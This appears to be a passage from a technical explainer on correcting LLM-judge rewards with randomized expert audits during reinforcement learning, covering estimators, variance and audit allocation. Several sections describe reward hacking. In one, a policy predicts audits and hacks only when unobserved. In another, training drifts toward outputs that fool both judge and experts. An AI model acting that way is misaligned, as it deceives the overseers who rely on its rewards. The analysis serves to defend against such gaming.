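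Guerdan and colleagues tested the method on data where they knew the true value. They took 1,000 real conversations from PRISM and used GPT-5's helpfulness ratings, on a scale of 1 to 100, as stand-ins for human ratings. They also took 300 conversations from DICES, each with 25 human ratings of harmfulness on a scale of 1 to 4. They varied the mismatch between the two populations, the dropout rate and the quality of the judge. The table gives averages over these conditions. Coverage is the share of 95 percent confidence intervals that contained the true value.

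| Method | PRISM error | PRISM coverage | DICES error | DICES coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human ratings, unweighted | 1.30 | 0% | 0.10 | 0% |
| Judge's ratings alone | 10.00 | 0% | 0.34 | 0% |
| Weighted human ratings, no judge | 25.49 | 0% | 0.17 | 7% |
| PPI++ (assumes a random sample) | 1.03 | 0% | 0.06 | 1% |
| Doubly robust, two parts of the weight estimated separately | 0.68 | 82% | 0.05 | 32% |
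| Doubly robust, weight estimated directly | 0.46 | 93% | 0.02 | 86% |

The two doubly robust methods differ only in how they estimate the weights, yet their coverage on DICES is 32 and 86 percent. Coverage also depends on the judge's quality. The better method reached valid coverage on both datasets when the judge's ratings had a correlation of at least 0.65 with the human ones. Real language models used as judges on DICES had lower correlations, from 0.23 for GPT-4o mini to 0.43 for GPT-5, and the models with higher correlations gave better coverage.

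Dropout at this scale is realistic. The DICES project excluded 15.4 percent of its raters for failing attention checks, and 6.9 percent of PRISM's participants completed the opening survey but then rated nothing. If an audit programme loses a similar share of its expert scores, random selection alone no longer determines which scores are available. The programme then has to estimate part of its weights, so the judge's accuracy affects the bias again.

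### Outputs that audits cannot reach

If an output has no chance of an audit, its reward is always J, including the judge's full error. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* and Li and colleagues audit only accepted outputs, which would avoid about 20 of the 50 audits in the running example. This is safe as long as the judge never rejects a correct output. If it did, those outputs would keep a reward of 0, and training would steer the policy away from them.

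Practical exclusions can have the same effect, for example if experts never see outputs above a certain length or in a language none of them reads. A fixed rule can also have this effect. If experts check only the 50 most suspicious outputs in every step, those outputs have an audit probability of 1 and all the others have a probability of 0.

A policy that can predict audits can create such a gap. Suppose it writes correct answers whenever an audit is coming and hacks otherwise. The overall audit rate may still be 5 percent, but the audit probability for a hack is zero, so every hack keeps its reward of 1. Drawing M after the policy has finished the output prevents this.

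Auditing the same randomly drawn prompts throughout training can bias the corrected reward. The policy learns from expert scores on those prompts and from judge scores on the others. By the second pass, its outputs may differ between the two sets, so they would no longer be independent of the draw. Making a new draw for each new output avoids this.

### Judges trained on the audits

The proof no longer holds if a step's audits are used to retrain the judge that scores the same step, even though audited outputs are good training data for the judge. In the extreme case, the retrained judge memorizes the expert scores and is otherwise unchanged. A wrongly accepted output then gets a reward of J = 1 if it isn't audited. If it is audited, the new J and the gap are both 0, so the reward is 0 instead of -19. The average reward is 0.95, the same as with substitution. A real judge would memorize less,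 but any fitting to the audited outputs shrinks their gaps in the same way.

The easiest solution is to freeze the judge before the draw and use this step's audits to improve it for the next step. Cross-fitting lets a trainer use the audits in the same step. With five folds of 200 outputs, the trainer fits five versions of the judge, each on the roughly 40 audits from four folds, and uses each version to score the fifth. Every expert score helps train a judge, but none affects the judge's score for its own output. Guerdan and colleagues and Ameur and colleagues use this method. If the lottery selects whole groups for audit, each group has to stay within one fold. Otherwise, an output's siblings would be in the judge's training data only when the output itself was audited, and J would depend on M.

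The term λJ(1 - M/p) averages zero if the judge weight λ is fixed, but not necessarily if λ is chosen to fit the current audits. Basing λ on earlier steps keeps it independent of the current audit draw. *ABC-Align* describes an earlier method, PP-SSL, that tunes a single weight of this kind during training.

A small violation of independence may be tolerable. The analysis in *Doubly Robust Policy Evaluation and Optimization* requires a reward model that is independent of the data, but in the paper's policy-learning experiments, the researchers fitted the model on the same data it was meant to correct. They acknowledged the violation, but expected the dependence to be weak and wanted to use all their data. The resulting classifiers were still substantially better than those trained with inverse-probability weighting alone. However, the reward model was linear, and a large neural judge can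 memorize far more.

### Audits in two waves

Early audits can show where later ones would be most useful. Ameur and colleagues give rules for using early audits to plan later ones without introducing bias. A random pilot wave comes first, and its labels can then set the audit probabilities for a second wave.

- Each episode belongs to one wave. The evaluator fixes the assignment before any audit, without using the labels.
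- Each episode's weight uses the audit probability from its own wave.
- Given the pilot results, the draws in the second wave are independent.
- Predictions for pilot episodes use no audit data from the second wave.

The last rule exists because pilot labels influence which second-wave episodes get audited. A prediction model trained on the second wave could therefore carry information about the pilot draw back to the pilot episodes.

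Fixed waves also rule out a second audit draw for unaudited pilot outputs. Two draws at 5 percent each would give an output a total audit probability of 1 - 0.95² = 0.0975. If the code still divided by 0.05, a wrongly accepted output would have an expected reward of 1 - 0.0975/0.05 = -0.95.

Successive training steps fit this scheme well because each step's outputs are new, and the trainer can use earlier audits to set the judge, λ and the audit probabilities before the next draw. Ameur and colleagues use the same structure for continuous monitoring, where the prediction and the audit rule for each new episode depend only on earlier episodes. Their confidence intervals also require a stable success rate, which a policy in training does not have, but each individual term is unbiased even without one.

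### Updates that are not linear

An unbiased reward gives an unbiased update only if the update is linear in the reward. For example, a method might discard every output with a reward of 0 or less and train the policy to imitate the rest. A wrongly accepted output has an average reward of 0, but in 19 cases out of 20 its reward is 1, and in the other it is -19. The method therefore discards the output only 1 time in 20 and imitates it almost as often as a correct one.

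Dividing by the group's standard deviation and clipping large rewards also break linearity. Li and colleagues point out that even when the gradient is unbiased, gradient clipping and adaptive optimizers make the change in the model's weights nonlinear. Both of their training setups used gradient clipping and AdamW, an adaptive optimizer that rescales each weight's update using its past gradients. In such a setup, the proof covers the gradient but not the resulting weight update.

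### Errors in the expert's score

On average, the corrected reward equals the expert's score R, even when R is wrong. If R is the true score plus an error e, the expected reward is also the true score plus e. Neither a better judge nor more audits would remove e.

Random expert mistakes do limited harm. If experts give the wrong score 5 percent of the time, regardless of the output, correct outputs get an average score of 0.95 and wrong ones 0.05. With centred advantages, the expected update keeps its direction and shrinks to 90 percent of its size.

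Systematic expert mistakes are more serious. Suppose 20 of the 100 wrongly accepted outputs also fool the experts. The gap between judge and expert scores is zero for these 20, so their reward is 1 whether or not they are audited. The other 80 have an average reward of 0, so training favours the outputs that fool both the judge and the experts. Li and colleagues assume a reliable strong check in their experiments and warn that a check with blind spots would push the policy towards those blind spots.

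Expert judgments can be quite imperfect. In METR's *Many SWE-bench-passing PRs would not be merged into main* (2026), software maintainers accepted only 68 percent of the benchmark's reference solutions, all of which pass its automated tests. If R were the maintainers' decision, reference solutions would have an average reward of 0.68. METR divides the agents' acceptance rates by this figure, which makes sense for comparing averages. Dividing a training reward by it would rescale every score equally, so any bias against a particular kind of solution would remain.

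If a more reliable check S exists, the same formula can correct the expert scores. Each audited output gets the stronger check with probability q, and R + (M₂/q)(S - R) replaces R, where M₂ is 1 if the output gets that check and 0 otherwise. The expected reward is then S. With p = 0.05 and q = 0.1, however, only about five outputs per step would get the stronger check, and any difference between S and R on those outputs would be multiplied by 200.

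## How much variance the judge removes

The audit-only reward and the corrected reward have the same average, so the benefit of the judge lies in how much noise it removes.

We can calculate this noise exactly. For a finished output, the only random part of λJ + (M/p)(R - λJ) is M. Its variance is p(1 - p), and dividing M by p divides the variance by p². The variance of the reward for that output is therefore

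((1 - p)/p) (R - λJ)².

At p = 0.05 the factor in front is 19. A wrongly accepted output, with a gap of -1, has a variance of 19, and an output on which judge and expert agree has none. Averaging over all outputs gives the audit noise:

audit noise = ((1 - p)/p) × mean of (R - λJ)².

The policy also writes different outputs each time it runs, some correct and some wrong. That adds the variance of R, which would remain even if experts checked everything. Because the reward averages R for each output, the two parts simply add up:

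total variance = variance of R + audit noise.

In the running example, R has a variance of 0.25, which no judge can reduce. The table shows the rest of the variance. Its last column gives the standard error of a step's mean reward, which is the mean's typical distance from the true value of 0.5.

| Reward | Mean squared gap | Audit noise | Total variance | Standard error of the mean of 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
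| Audit-only (λ = 0) | 0.5 | 9.5 | 9.75 | 0.099 |
| Best constant in place of a judge | 0.25 | 4.75 | 5.00 | 0.071 |
| Corrected reward (λ = 1) | 0.1 | 1.9 | 2.15 | 0.046 |
| Best judge weight (λ = 0.83) | 0.083 | 1.58 | 1.83 | 0.043 |
| Expert audit of every output | 0 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.016 |

The second row sets J to 0.5 for every output. This halves the audit noise, so much of the noise in the audit-only reward comes from treating every unaudited output as a 0. With the constant, the estimate is exactly as precise as a plain average of 50 expert scores, with a standard error of 0.071, which makes the constant the fair baseline for a judge.

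The mean of the judge's scores has a standard error of only 0.015, but it is 0.1 too high. The corrected reward's mean is typically off by less than 0.05. In a step with fewer than about 190 outputs, the judge's mean would typically have the smaller error. But if the policy stayed the same for 25 steps, averaging over them would reduce the corrected reward's standard error to 0.009, while the judge's mean would still be 0.1 too high.

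These standard errors treat the 1,000 outputs as independent, but outputs for the same prompt tend to be right or wrong together. This correlation makes the mean of R noisier. It doesn't change the audit noise, because the audit draws are separate.

### The best judge weight

To find the best λ, expand the mean squared gap:

mean of R² - 2λ × mean of RJ + λ² × mean of J².

The variance is lowest at λ = (mean of RJ)/(mean of J²). When all scores are 0 or 1, this λ is the fraction of accepted outputs that are correct, 500/600 = 0.83.

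With this weight, a wrongly accepted output gets -15.8 when an audit catches it, instead of -19. The reward for a correct output becomes slightly noisy, at 0.83 without an audit and 4.17 with one. The total variance still falls, because variance squares each deviation from the mean, so the largest deviations contribute most.

The exact weight λ hardly matters in this example. The audit noise is 1.58 + 11.4(λ - 0.83)², so a weight of 0.7 gives 1.79, still below the 1.9 of the plain corrected reward. Any weight between about 0.31 and 1.36 gives less noise than the constant.

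If the judge also rejects correct outputs, λJ needs an added constant, making it c + λJ. Estimators that divide by the actual number of audits don't need the constant, because it cancels. With the constant included, the best weight λ is the covariance of R and J divided by the variance of J. For 0-or-1 scores, the best c + λJ is the share of correct outputs among those with the same verdict. In the running example, that share is 0.83 for accepted outputs and 0 for rejected ones, so c is zero.

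*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) proves that this calibrated form is the most precise available in large samples, provided that outputs are chosen at random for expert labelling and the only other information about them is the judge's score. Its formula is the corrected reward with J replaced by the average expert score among outputs that received the same judge score. For 0-or-1 scores, tuning λ achieves the same precision.

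For finer scores, a single λ may not be enough. Chen and colleagues simulated a judge that rates outputs 1, 2 or 3, where the true average quality at a rating of 3 ranged from 3 to 9. When that average was 3, every correction method did equally well. As it rose, a straight line through the ratings fitted the true quality less well. Estimates with λ = 1 or a tuned λ stayed unbiased but had wider confidence intervals than estimates from methods that learned a separate value for each rating.

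### What a correlation is worth

With the best constant and weight, the mean squared gap is (1 - ρ²) times the variance of R, where ρ is the correlation between judge and expert scores. The total variance is then

(variance of R / p) × [1 - (1 - p)ρ²].

If the best constant replaces the judge's score, the variance is (variance of R)/p. Using the judge multiplies this variance by 1 - (1 - p)ρ², so each audit with the judge is worth 1/(1 - (1 - p)ρ²) audits without it.

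| Correlation ρ | Gain in effective labels at p = 0.05 | What 50 audits are worth | Limit of the gain with unlimited judging |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1.3 | 66 | 1.3 |
| 0.7 | 1.9 | 94 | 2.0 |
| 0.82 (running example) | 2.7 | 136 | 3.0 |
| 0.9 | 4.3 | 217 | 5.3 |

Because the correlation enters as its square, a judge with ρ = 0.5 saves less than a quarter of the expert labels.

The last column follows from letting p shrink while the number of audits stays the same. The variance ratio then approaches 1 - ρ² but cannot go below it. Scoring more outputs makes the judge's average score more precise, but only audits show how far that average is from the expert's. In the running example, having the judge score 10,000 outputs instead of 1,000, still with 50 audits, would reduce the standard error from 0.043 to 0.041, and further outputs would change it by less than 0.001. Auditing 100 of the original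 1,000 outputs would reduce the standard error to 0.032.

Dorner, Nastl and Hardt (2024) prove in *Limits to scalable evaluation at the frontier* that when scores are 0 or 1 and experts label a uniformly random sample of outputs, no unbiased estimate that uses only the judge's and experts' scores can exceed this limit, a gain of 1/(1 - ρ²). Exceeding it requires extra information about individual outputs, unequal audit probabilities or an estimator that accepts some bias.

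### Why a judge may save at most half the labels

Developers often report how frequently a judge agrees with experts, but agreement can be high even when correlation is low. Suppose 90 percent of outputs are correct, and a judge accepts a random 90 percent of them without reading any. It agrees with the expert on 0.9 × 0.9 + 0.1 × 0.1 = 82 percent of outputs and has no average bias, yet its correlation with the expert is zero. Dorner and colleagues show that such a judge can have any agreement rate from 50 percent up to, but not including, 100 percent.

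The main result is that if the judge agrees with the expert at least 50 percent of the time, but no more often than the policy is correct, ρ² cannot exceed 0.5, so the judge can at most double the effective number of labels.

Suppose a policy gets 900 of 1,000 outputs right and a judge makes 100 mistakes. In the most favourable case, the judge rejects all 100 wrong outputs along with 100 correct ones. All 800 accepted outputs are then correct, as are half of the 200 rejected ones. The remaining variance is 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.05, compared with 0.09 without the judge, so the judge reduces variance by a factor of at most 1.8. If all 100 mistakes were instead wrong outputs that the judge accepted, it would accept everything and provide no information.

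This bound doesn't cover the running example, because the judge agrees with the expert on 90 percent of outputs and the policy is right on only 50 percent. In a more general version by Dorner and colleagues, a judge that makes ε times as many mistakes as the policy can gain at most 2/ε. The judge here makes 100 mistakes to the policy's 500, so ε is 0.2 and the bound is 10, well above the actual limit of 3.

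Training could bring the policy under the stricter bound. Suppose it learns to solve the 400 problems whose answers the judge rejected but leaves the 100 wrongly accepted outputs unchanged. The judge still agrees with the expert on 90 percent of outputs, but it now accepts all of them, so its correlation with the expert is undefined. Using a constant 0.9 in place of the judge's score gives an audit noise of 1.71, compared with 1.9 for the corrected reward with λ = 1. The judge no longer helps, but the unchanged agreement rate wouldn't show this.

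The bound matters less in practice when checking an answer is easier than solving the problem. A judge that runs tests on a program may make far fewer mistakes than the model that wrote it. The bound is more likely to apply to a language model that has to solve a problem itself to grade an answer.

### Savings that researchers have measured

Chaganty, Mussmann and Liang (2018), in *The price of debiasing automatic metrics in natural language evaluation*, used a control variate of this kind before language models were commonly used as judges. Their judges were automatic metrics such as BLEU and ROUGE, which mostly count words shared with a reference text. They collected about 10,000 human judgments of summaries and answers to questions, and the correction reduced the number of human judgments needed by only 7 to 13 percent. For one question-answering system, the correlation between ROUGE and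 human judgment was 0.31, so the formula above would give a gain of about 1.1.

The human scores were also noisy. If two people rate the same summary differently, even a metric that perfectly predicts the average rating can't predict either person's score. Chaganty and colleagues write the limiting gain as

(1 + γ)/(1 - ρ² + γ),

where ρ is now the correlation with the average human score and γ is the variance between annotators divided by the variance of that average score. Ratings of overall summary quality had γ = 1.00, so a perfect metric could have done no more than double the effective labels. Asking people to edit the summary, and measuring how much they changed, reduced γ to 0.36 and raised this ceiling to 3.8. For training rewards, then, a clearer scoring guide for the experts may be worth as much as a better judge.

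Language models correlate better with human scores than those metrics did, but the gains are still modest. Dorner and colleagues calculated the largest possible gain on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of general knowledge, with several models as judges. It stayed below a factor of 2 except when the strongest models judged the much weaker Llama 2 7B. On MT-Bench, which compares chatbot answers, the gain with GPT-4 as judge came close to 2 for some models but never reached it. Using the judge's probability for an answer instead of a yes-or-no verdict always helped, and pushed the gain slightly above 2 for a model 5 percent less accurate than the judge. Earlier studies they reviewed rarely found gains above 50 percent and never as much as 100 percent. The judges were models from 2024 or earlier, so newer ones may do better on these tests, but the bound does not depend on the model.

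Chen and colleagues tested newer judges on Chatbot Arena, a site where people compare two anonymous chatbot answers and vote for the better one. GPT-4o mini and GPT-5.2 predicted these votes for three pairings of Claude Opus 4 with another model, with 414 to 494 votes each. They treated a random 10 percent of the votes as known and repeated this 1,000 times. The 90 percent confidence intervals on the win rate had these average widths:

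| Method | Width of interval |
|---|---|
| Correction with tuned λ | 0.27 to 0.30 |
| Correction with λ = 1 | 0.35 to 0.44 |
| Adjustment by the judge's error rates | 0.76 to 0.96 |

The table has no row for the human votes alone, which makes the judges look more useful than they should. With a win rate near one half, a textbook interval from 41 to 49 votes would be about 0.23 to 0.26 wide, so even the tuned correction shows no gain over ignoring the judge. The judges' estimated error rates explain why, since they imply correlations with the human votes of only about 0.14 to 0.47. At p = 0.1, correlations in that range would reduce variance by as much as collecting 2 to 24 percent more labels.

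The second row also shows why λ = 1 is risky with a weak judge. For 0-or-1 scores, the mean squared gap at λ = 1 is the rate at which the judge and expert disagree. If the best constant replaces the judge's score, the mean squared gap is the variance of R, which is never above 0.25. A judge that disagrees with the expert on 40 percent of outputs therefore makes the estimate considerably noisier than using no judge. In the running example, the judge and expert disagree on only 10 percent of outputs, so λ = 1 is fine.

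The last row is the error-rate shortcut described earlier, which works backwards from the judge's average score. In the running example, the judge accepts every correct output and rejects 80 percent of the wrong ones, so the estimate is (0.6 + 0.8 - 1)/(1 + 0.8 - 1) = 0.5. For a weak judge, the denominator is close to zero, which magnifies every sampling error. The weakest judges in the Arena test had a denominator of 0.14, which magnifies errors about seven times. Chen and colleagues prove that in large samples this method is always noisier than the correction with λ = 1, unless the judge is perfect.

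In *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026) favour the error-rate method because it still works when the share of correct outputs changes, as long as the error rates stay the same. They also calculated how accurate a judge must be for their method to beat human labels alone. None of the judges they tested on Chatbot Arena was accurate enough, although the stronger ones came closer.

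On this evidence, the running example's gain of 2.7 is optimistic for a language model judging open-ended answers, but more plausible for a partial test suite whose only mistakes are missed failures.

### When weighting adds noise

In *Causal Judge Evaluation*, Landesberg and Narayan (2025) report a much larger saving. They compared five chatbot policies on 4,961 Chatbot Arena prompts, with GPT-5 as the expert. Their method fits a curve that converts a cheap judge's score, and optionally the answer's length, into the expected expert score. With expert labels on 5 percent of the data, it ordered 99 percent of policy pairs correctly at a fourteenth of the cost.

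This figure seems to compare the method's cost with the cost of having experts label everything. It does not measure a gain in effective labels. An expert score cost 16 times as much as a judge score, so if a judge score costs one unit, expert scores for all five policies would cost 80 units per prompt. Judge scores for all five, plus expert scores for one policy on 5 percent of the prompts, would cost 5 + 0.8 = 5.8 units, or about a fourteenth as much. The saving depends on reusing one policy's expert labels for the other four. A fair test of the judge's contribution would compare the method with using the same small number of expert labels and no judge.

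Reusing labels also has a risk, because the conversion from judge scores to expert scores may not hold for a new policy. Landesberg and Narayan therefore test whether the average gap between expert and converted judge scores is zero for each one. The conversion passed for three of the other policies, but it was off by 0.31 on average for one designed to be unhelpful.

The study also compared two ways of using the converted scores. The direct method generates new answers from each policy and scores them. The doubly robust method also uses old answers from another policy, weighting their errors by the policy ratio. The direct method ordered 94.4 percent of pairs correctly and the doubly robust method 94.1 percent, although Landesberg and Narayan had expected the doubly robust method to do better. Weighting old answers without a prediction for the new ones did no better than chance, at 47 percent,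 even after the researchers smoothed the weights.

The problem was poor overlap between the old and new policies' answers. For each policy, Landesberg and Narayan defined a typical region that contains 90 percent of its answers. When the policies differed meaningfully, only 19 to 49 percent of the old answers fell in the new policy's region. Smoothing the weights stops a few answers from dominating the estimate, but it can't supply answers that the old policy rarely wrote.

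This finding is a reason not to correct fresh judge scores with old audits after the policy has changed a lot. It does not apply to the audit weight, because every output of the current policy has the same chance of an audit. The direct method's most reliable confidence intervals use a correction of the same form as the corrected reward, adding the average gap on the labelled answers. These intervals contained the true value about 95 percent of the time, while intervals based on raw judge scores never did.

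### Noise in the gradient

The savings above all concern the average score of a policy. Training needs the gradient, where each output's reward multiplies ∇ log π. The audit noise of one output's contribution is therefore

((1 - p)/p) (R - λJ)² ‖∇ log π‖²,

where the last factor is the squared length of the gradient of its log-probability. A judge's error on an output with a large gradient matters much more than the same error on an output with a small one.

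The two-output example from the first section shows how much difference this can make. The correct output has probability 0.2 and a gradient of +0.8, the wrong one has probability 0.8 and a gradient of -0.2, and the judge accepts both. At p = 0.05, the audit noise for different judge weights is as follows.

| Judge weight λ | Audit noise in the reward | Audit noise in the gradient |
|---|---|---|
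| 0 | 3.80 | 2.43 |
| 0.2 | 3.04 | 1.58 |
| 0.8 | 9.88 | 0.49 |
| 1 | 15.20 | 0.61 |

This judge is wrong 80 percent of the time, and the corrected reward is four times as noisy as the audit-only reward. But the corrected reward produces a gradient with only a quarter of the noise that the audit-only reward produces, because the judge's errors all fall on the output with the small gradient. The judge is right about the rarer output with the large gradient. The best judge weight λ is 0.2 for the reward and 0.8 for the gradient. A weight tuned on average scores can therefore be badly wrong for training, so the tuning should weight each squared gap by the squared length of the gradient.

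Reinforcement learning already uses another control variate, the baseline that we subtract from the reward. The baseline is often a value estimate, which predicts the average reward for a prompt. Chaganty and colleagues cite Greensmith, Bartlett and Baxter (2004) for this use of control variates in policy gradients. The judge and the baseline reduce different parts of the variance.

If experts audited everything in the two-output example, the gradient estimate would be 0.8 × 1 = 0.8 when the policy writes the correct output and 0 when it writes the wrong one. Its average is 0.16 and its variance is 0.10. With a baseline of 0.8, the estimates become 0.2 × 0.8 = 0.16 and (-0.8) × (-0.2) = 0.16. Because both are equal, the baseline has removed all the variance that came from which output the policy wrote.

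The baseline doesn't reduce the audit noise, however. With the corrected reward, a wrong output contributes -0.2 without an audit and 3.8 with one. If we subtract the baseline first, these become -0.04 and 3.96, which are still 4 apart, and the audit noise in the gradient is still 0.61. A perfect judge would do the reverse, removing the 0.61 and leaving the 0.10.

Unlike the baseline, the judge's score can depend on the output, because the audits cancel the judge's average effect. A value estimate can reduce some audit noise if it also replaces the judge in the correction, as the constant 0.5 does in the first table, but it assigns the same value to correct and wrong answers to the same prompt.

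### Tuning the judge weight during training

The best weight for the gradient depends on the judge's errors and on the policy, neither of which the trainer knows in advance. *Prediction-Powered Semi-Supervised Learning with Online Power Tuning* (Shoham, Dorfman and colleagues, 2025) describes PP-SSL, which adjusts this weight, λ, at every training step. The method applies to supervised learning, where a model learns from examples with known answers. A fixed "teacher" model serves as the judge and guesses the answers for a large set of unlabelled examples.

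Each step uses n labelled and N unlabelled examples and computes three average gradients:

- g, from the labelled examples with their true labels
- g_T, from the same labelled examples with the teacher's labels
- h_T, from the unlabelled examples with the teacher's labels

The model then updates on

g + λ(h_T - g_T).

Both sets of examples come from the same source, so h_T - g_T has mean zero and serves as a control variate. If the teacher is good, g_T has nearly the same random error as g, so subtracting g_T from g removes most of that error.

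Shoham and colleagues derive an upper bound on the variance of this update. Write σ² for the variance of a single example's gradient with its true label, and σ_e² for the variance of the difference that the teacher's label makes to it. The bound is lowest at

λ = [N/(N + n)] × σ²/(σ² + σ_e²).

With this weight, using the teacher multiplies the bound by 1 - (1 - p) σ²/(σ² + σ_e²), where p is the labelled share n/(N + n). This factor has the same form as the variance ratio derived earlier, with σ²/(σ² + σ_e²) in place of ρ². The bound falls to p times its original value if the teacher is perfect and doesn't change if the teacher is useless.

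This λ minimizes the bound rather than the variance itself. For estimating the mean score in the running example, σ² is 0.25 and σ_e² is 0.09, so the formula gives λ = 0.70. The λ that minimizes this estimator's variance is 0.79, which is the earlier 0.83 multiplied by the unlabelled share of 0.95.

The method for tuning λ avoids both this gap and the need to know σ² and σ_e². The average squared length of the update equals the squared length of the true gradient plus the update's variance. Since λ does not affect the true gradient, any change in λ that lowers the average squared length also lowers the variance. After each step, PP-SSL calculates how the squared length would have changed with λ and moves λ a little in the direction that reduces it. It does this with AdaGrad, which takes smaller steps as past gradients accumulate. The new λ applies only from the next batch on.

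Lower variance makes training faster. In the analysis by Shoham and colleagues, the error after T steps shrinks in proportion to √(V/T) plus a smaller term, where V is the variance bound. Once noise dominates, halving V halves the number of steps needed to reach a given error. They also prove that learning λ during training adds only lower-order terms compared with knowing the best fixed λ from the start. They report that when the teacher was poor on one subgroup of the data, PP-SSL did better than both ordinary training on the teacher's labels and similar corrections with λ set in advance. The experiments covered regression and classification, on real and synthetic data.

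The same rule could tune the judge weight in reinforcement learning. The trainer would measure the squared length of the policy gradient, which gives more weight to errors on outputs with large gradients. But Shoham and colleagues studied a fixed teacher and a fixed source of examples, while a policy in training changes the outputs its judge scores. Their guarantee compares PP-SSL with the best single λ for the whole run. If the judge became much less reliable halfway through, no single λ would suit both halves, and λ would adjust slowly because AdaGrad's steps shrink over time.

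## Which outputs to audit, and how often

So far, every output has had the same 5 percent chance of an audit. The training code can instead give each output its own audit probability and divide the output's gap by that probability. As long as these probabilities meet the earlier conditions, the corrected reward still equals R on average, and the choice of probabilities changes only the noise.

### The probabilities that minimize noise

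Sort the outputs into kinds that the code can tell apart before any audit, for example by the judge's score. Kind k makes up a share s_k of all outputs, has a mean squared gap of g_k² between expert and judge, and gets audit probability p_k. The audit noise is then

Σ s_k (1/p_k - 1) g_k²,

and the budget fixes the average audit probability, Σ s_k p_k, at B = 0.05.

One extra audit spent on kind k reduces this noise in proportion to g_k²/p_k². If that figure is higher for one kind than for another, moving audits towards it lowers the total. No such move remains once g_k/p_k is the same for every kind, so the best probabilities are proportional to the root mean squared gap:

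p_k = B g_k / Σ s_j g_j.

In the running example, uniform audits give a noise of 1.9. The judge makes no mistakes on the 400 rejected outputs, so their g is zero and the formula gives them no audits. Spreading the 50 audits over the 600 accepted outputs raises each one's audit probability to 0.083. A caught output now gets 1 - 12 = -11 instead of -19, and the noise falls to 1.1.

As before, skipping the rejected outputs is safe only if the judge never rejects a correct one.

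Now suppose a feature such as an unusual test function splits the accepted outputs into two groups. A suspicious group of 200 contains 80 wrong outputs (40 percent), and the other 400 contain 20 (5 percent). The root mean squared gaps are √0.4 = 0.63 and √0.05 = 0.22, so the audit probabilities are 0.146 and 0.052, and the noise is 0.83. Uniform audits would need about 107 expert checks per step to match that noise level.

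| Audit rule, 50 audits per step | Rejected | Accepted, suspicious | Accepted, other | Audit noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 1.9 |
| Accepted outputs only | 0 | 0.083 | 0.083 | 1.1 |
| Proportional to the error rate | 0 | 0.2 | 0.025 | 1.1 |
| Proportional to the root mean squared gap | 0 | 0.146 | 0.052 | 0.83 |
| The same, with 1 percent for rejected outputs | 0.01 | 0.135 | 0.048 | 0.91 |

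In the third row, the suspicious outputs are audited eight times as often as the other accepted outputs because they are eight times as likely to be wrong. This gains nothing over auditing all accepted outputs at the same rate, because the 20 errors in the other group now carry a weight of 40. Auditing in proportion to the square root of the error rate makes the ratio 2.8 instead of 8.

Guarding against wrong rejections raises the noise from 0.83 to 0.91 if there are none (last row). If there are some, the reward stays unbiased, but each wrongly rejected output gets a reward of 100 when an audit finds it, and ten such outputs would add about 1 to the noise.

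Knowing which outputs are suspicious can also improve the judge's score. If the judge's weight is 0.6 for suspicious outputs and 0.95 for the others, the best audit probabilities become 0.132 and 0.059, respectively, and the noise falls to 0.62.

### Allocation for a policy gradient

In a policy gradient, each gap multiplies ∇ log π, so the best audit probability is proportional to the gap times the length of ∇ log π. If that length varies among outputs of the same kind, the rule uses the root mean square of the product. Zrnic and Candès derive a similar rule for regression coefficients, which gives more weight to the model's error on data points that influence the coefficient more.

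This can reverse the ranking. Suppose the log-probability gradients have length 1 for the suspicious outputs and length 3 for the 400 less suspicious ones. The products are then 0.63 for the suspicious group and 0.67 for the other, so the best probabilities are almost equal, at 0.080 and 0.085. These probabilities give a gradient noise of 2.86. The probabilities that were best for the mean reward, 0.146 and 0.052, give 3.76, which is worse than auditing all accepted outputs equally. Measuring each output's gradient separately takes extra computation, so a trainer may have to use a rough estimate.

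Li and colleagues choose audits to push the policy away from hacks as strongly as possible, rather than to minimize noise, so they start with groups with few passes.

### How often to audit

The budget of 5 percent has been a given, but it is also a choice. A trainer could generate fewer outputs and audit more of them, or the reverse. Angelopoulos, Eisenstein and colleagues (2025), in *Cost-Optimal Active AI Model Evaluation*, work out the best balance for estimating a mean score. If a judge score costs c_J, an expert score costs c_R, the mean squared gap is D and the variance of the expert scores is V, the best uniform audit probability is

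p = √[ (c_J / c_R) × D / (V - D) ].

In the running example, D is 0.1 and V is 0.25. If an expert check costs 100 times as much as a judge score, the best audit rate p is 8.2 percent. The best rate would be 5 percent if an expert check cost about 270 times as much. The exact rate matters little. At a cost ratio of 100, auditing 5 percent of outputs instead of 8.2 percent raises the cost of the same precision by only about 2 percent. In training, c_J should also include the cost of generating the output, which raises the best audit rate.

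If D is close to or above V, the formula no longer applies, and the best policy is to have experts score every output. The judge's scores are then no more useful than a constant, so paying for them is a waste.

When the audit probability can vary between outputs, Angelopoulos and colleagues arrive at the same proportional rule, with probabilities capped at 1. The cap has no effect at a 5 percent budget. At a 40 percent budget, the proportional rule would give the suspicious outputs a probability of 1.17, so the code should audit all 200 of them and spread the other 200 audits over the remaining 400 accepted outputs.

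### Predicting the judge's errors

These calculations used error rates of 40 and 5 percent, which nobody knows before the audits. Neyman allocation, a survey method that samples each group in proportion to its size times its standard deviation, has the same problem. *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) applies the method to model outputs grouped by the model's confidence, and calls it an "oracle" because the standard deviations depend on labels that are not yet available.

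In practice, the trainer has to predict the judge's errors. For numerical labels, Zrnic and Candès train a second model to predict the size of the first model's error, preferably on data that the first model has not seen. For yes-or-no labels, they use the first model's own probabilities. If it assigns its answer a probability of 0.9, the estimated chance of error is 0.1. They then set the audit probability in proportion to the predicted error and average it with a uniform probability.

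For yes-or-no labels, their measure is proportional to the error rate rather than to its square root, which is the mistake in the third row of the table. The averaging largely offsets this mistake. In the running example, averaging those probabilities equally with uniform audits of the accepted outputs gives 0.142 and 0.054, almost exactly the best values, and a noise of 0.83.

Zrnic and Candès update the model and the sampling rule as labels arrive. Their estimate of a mean stays unbiased because each decision uses only earlier data. Across opinion surveys, census data and protein data, the largest saving they report is more than 80 percent of the labels that a conventional estimate would need. The conventional estimate uses no model, so the saving comes from both the predictions and the choice of what to label.

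During training, we can fit a predictor of the judge's errors to the run's earlier audits, much like in the two-wave audits described earlier. But uniform audits in the running example find only about five errors per step, and old audits become less relevant as the policy changes. The predictor is especially likely to miss a new hack, because past audits contain nothing like it.

### Confidently wrong predictions

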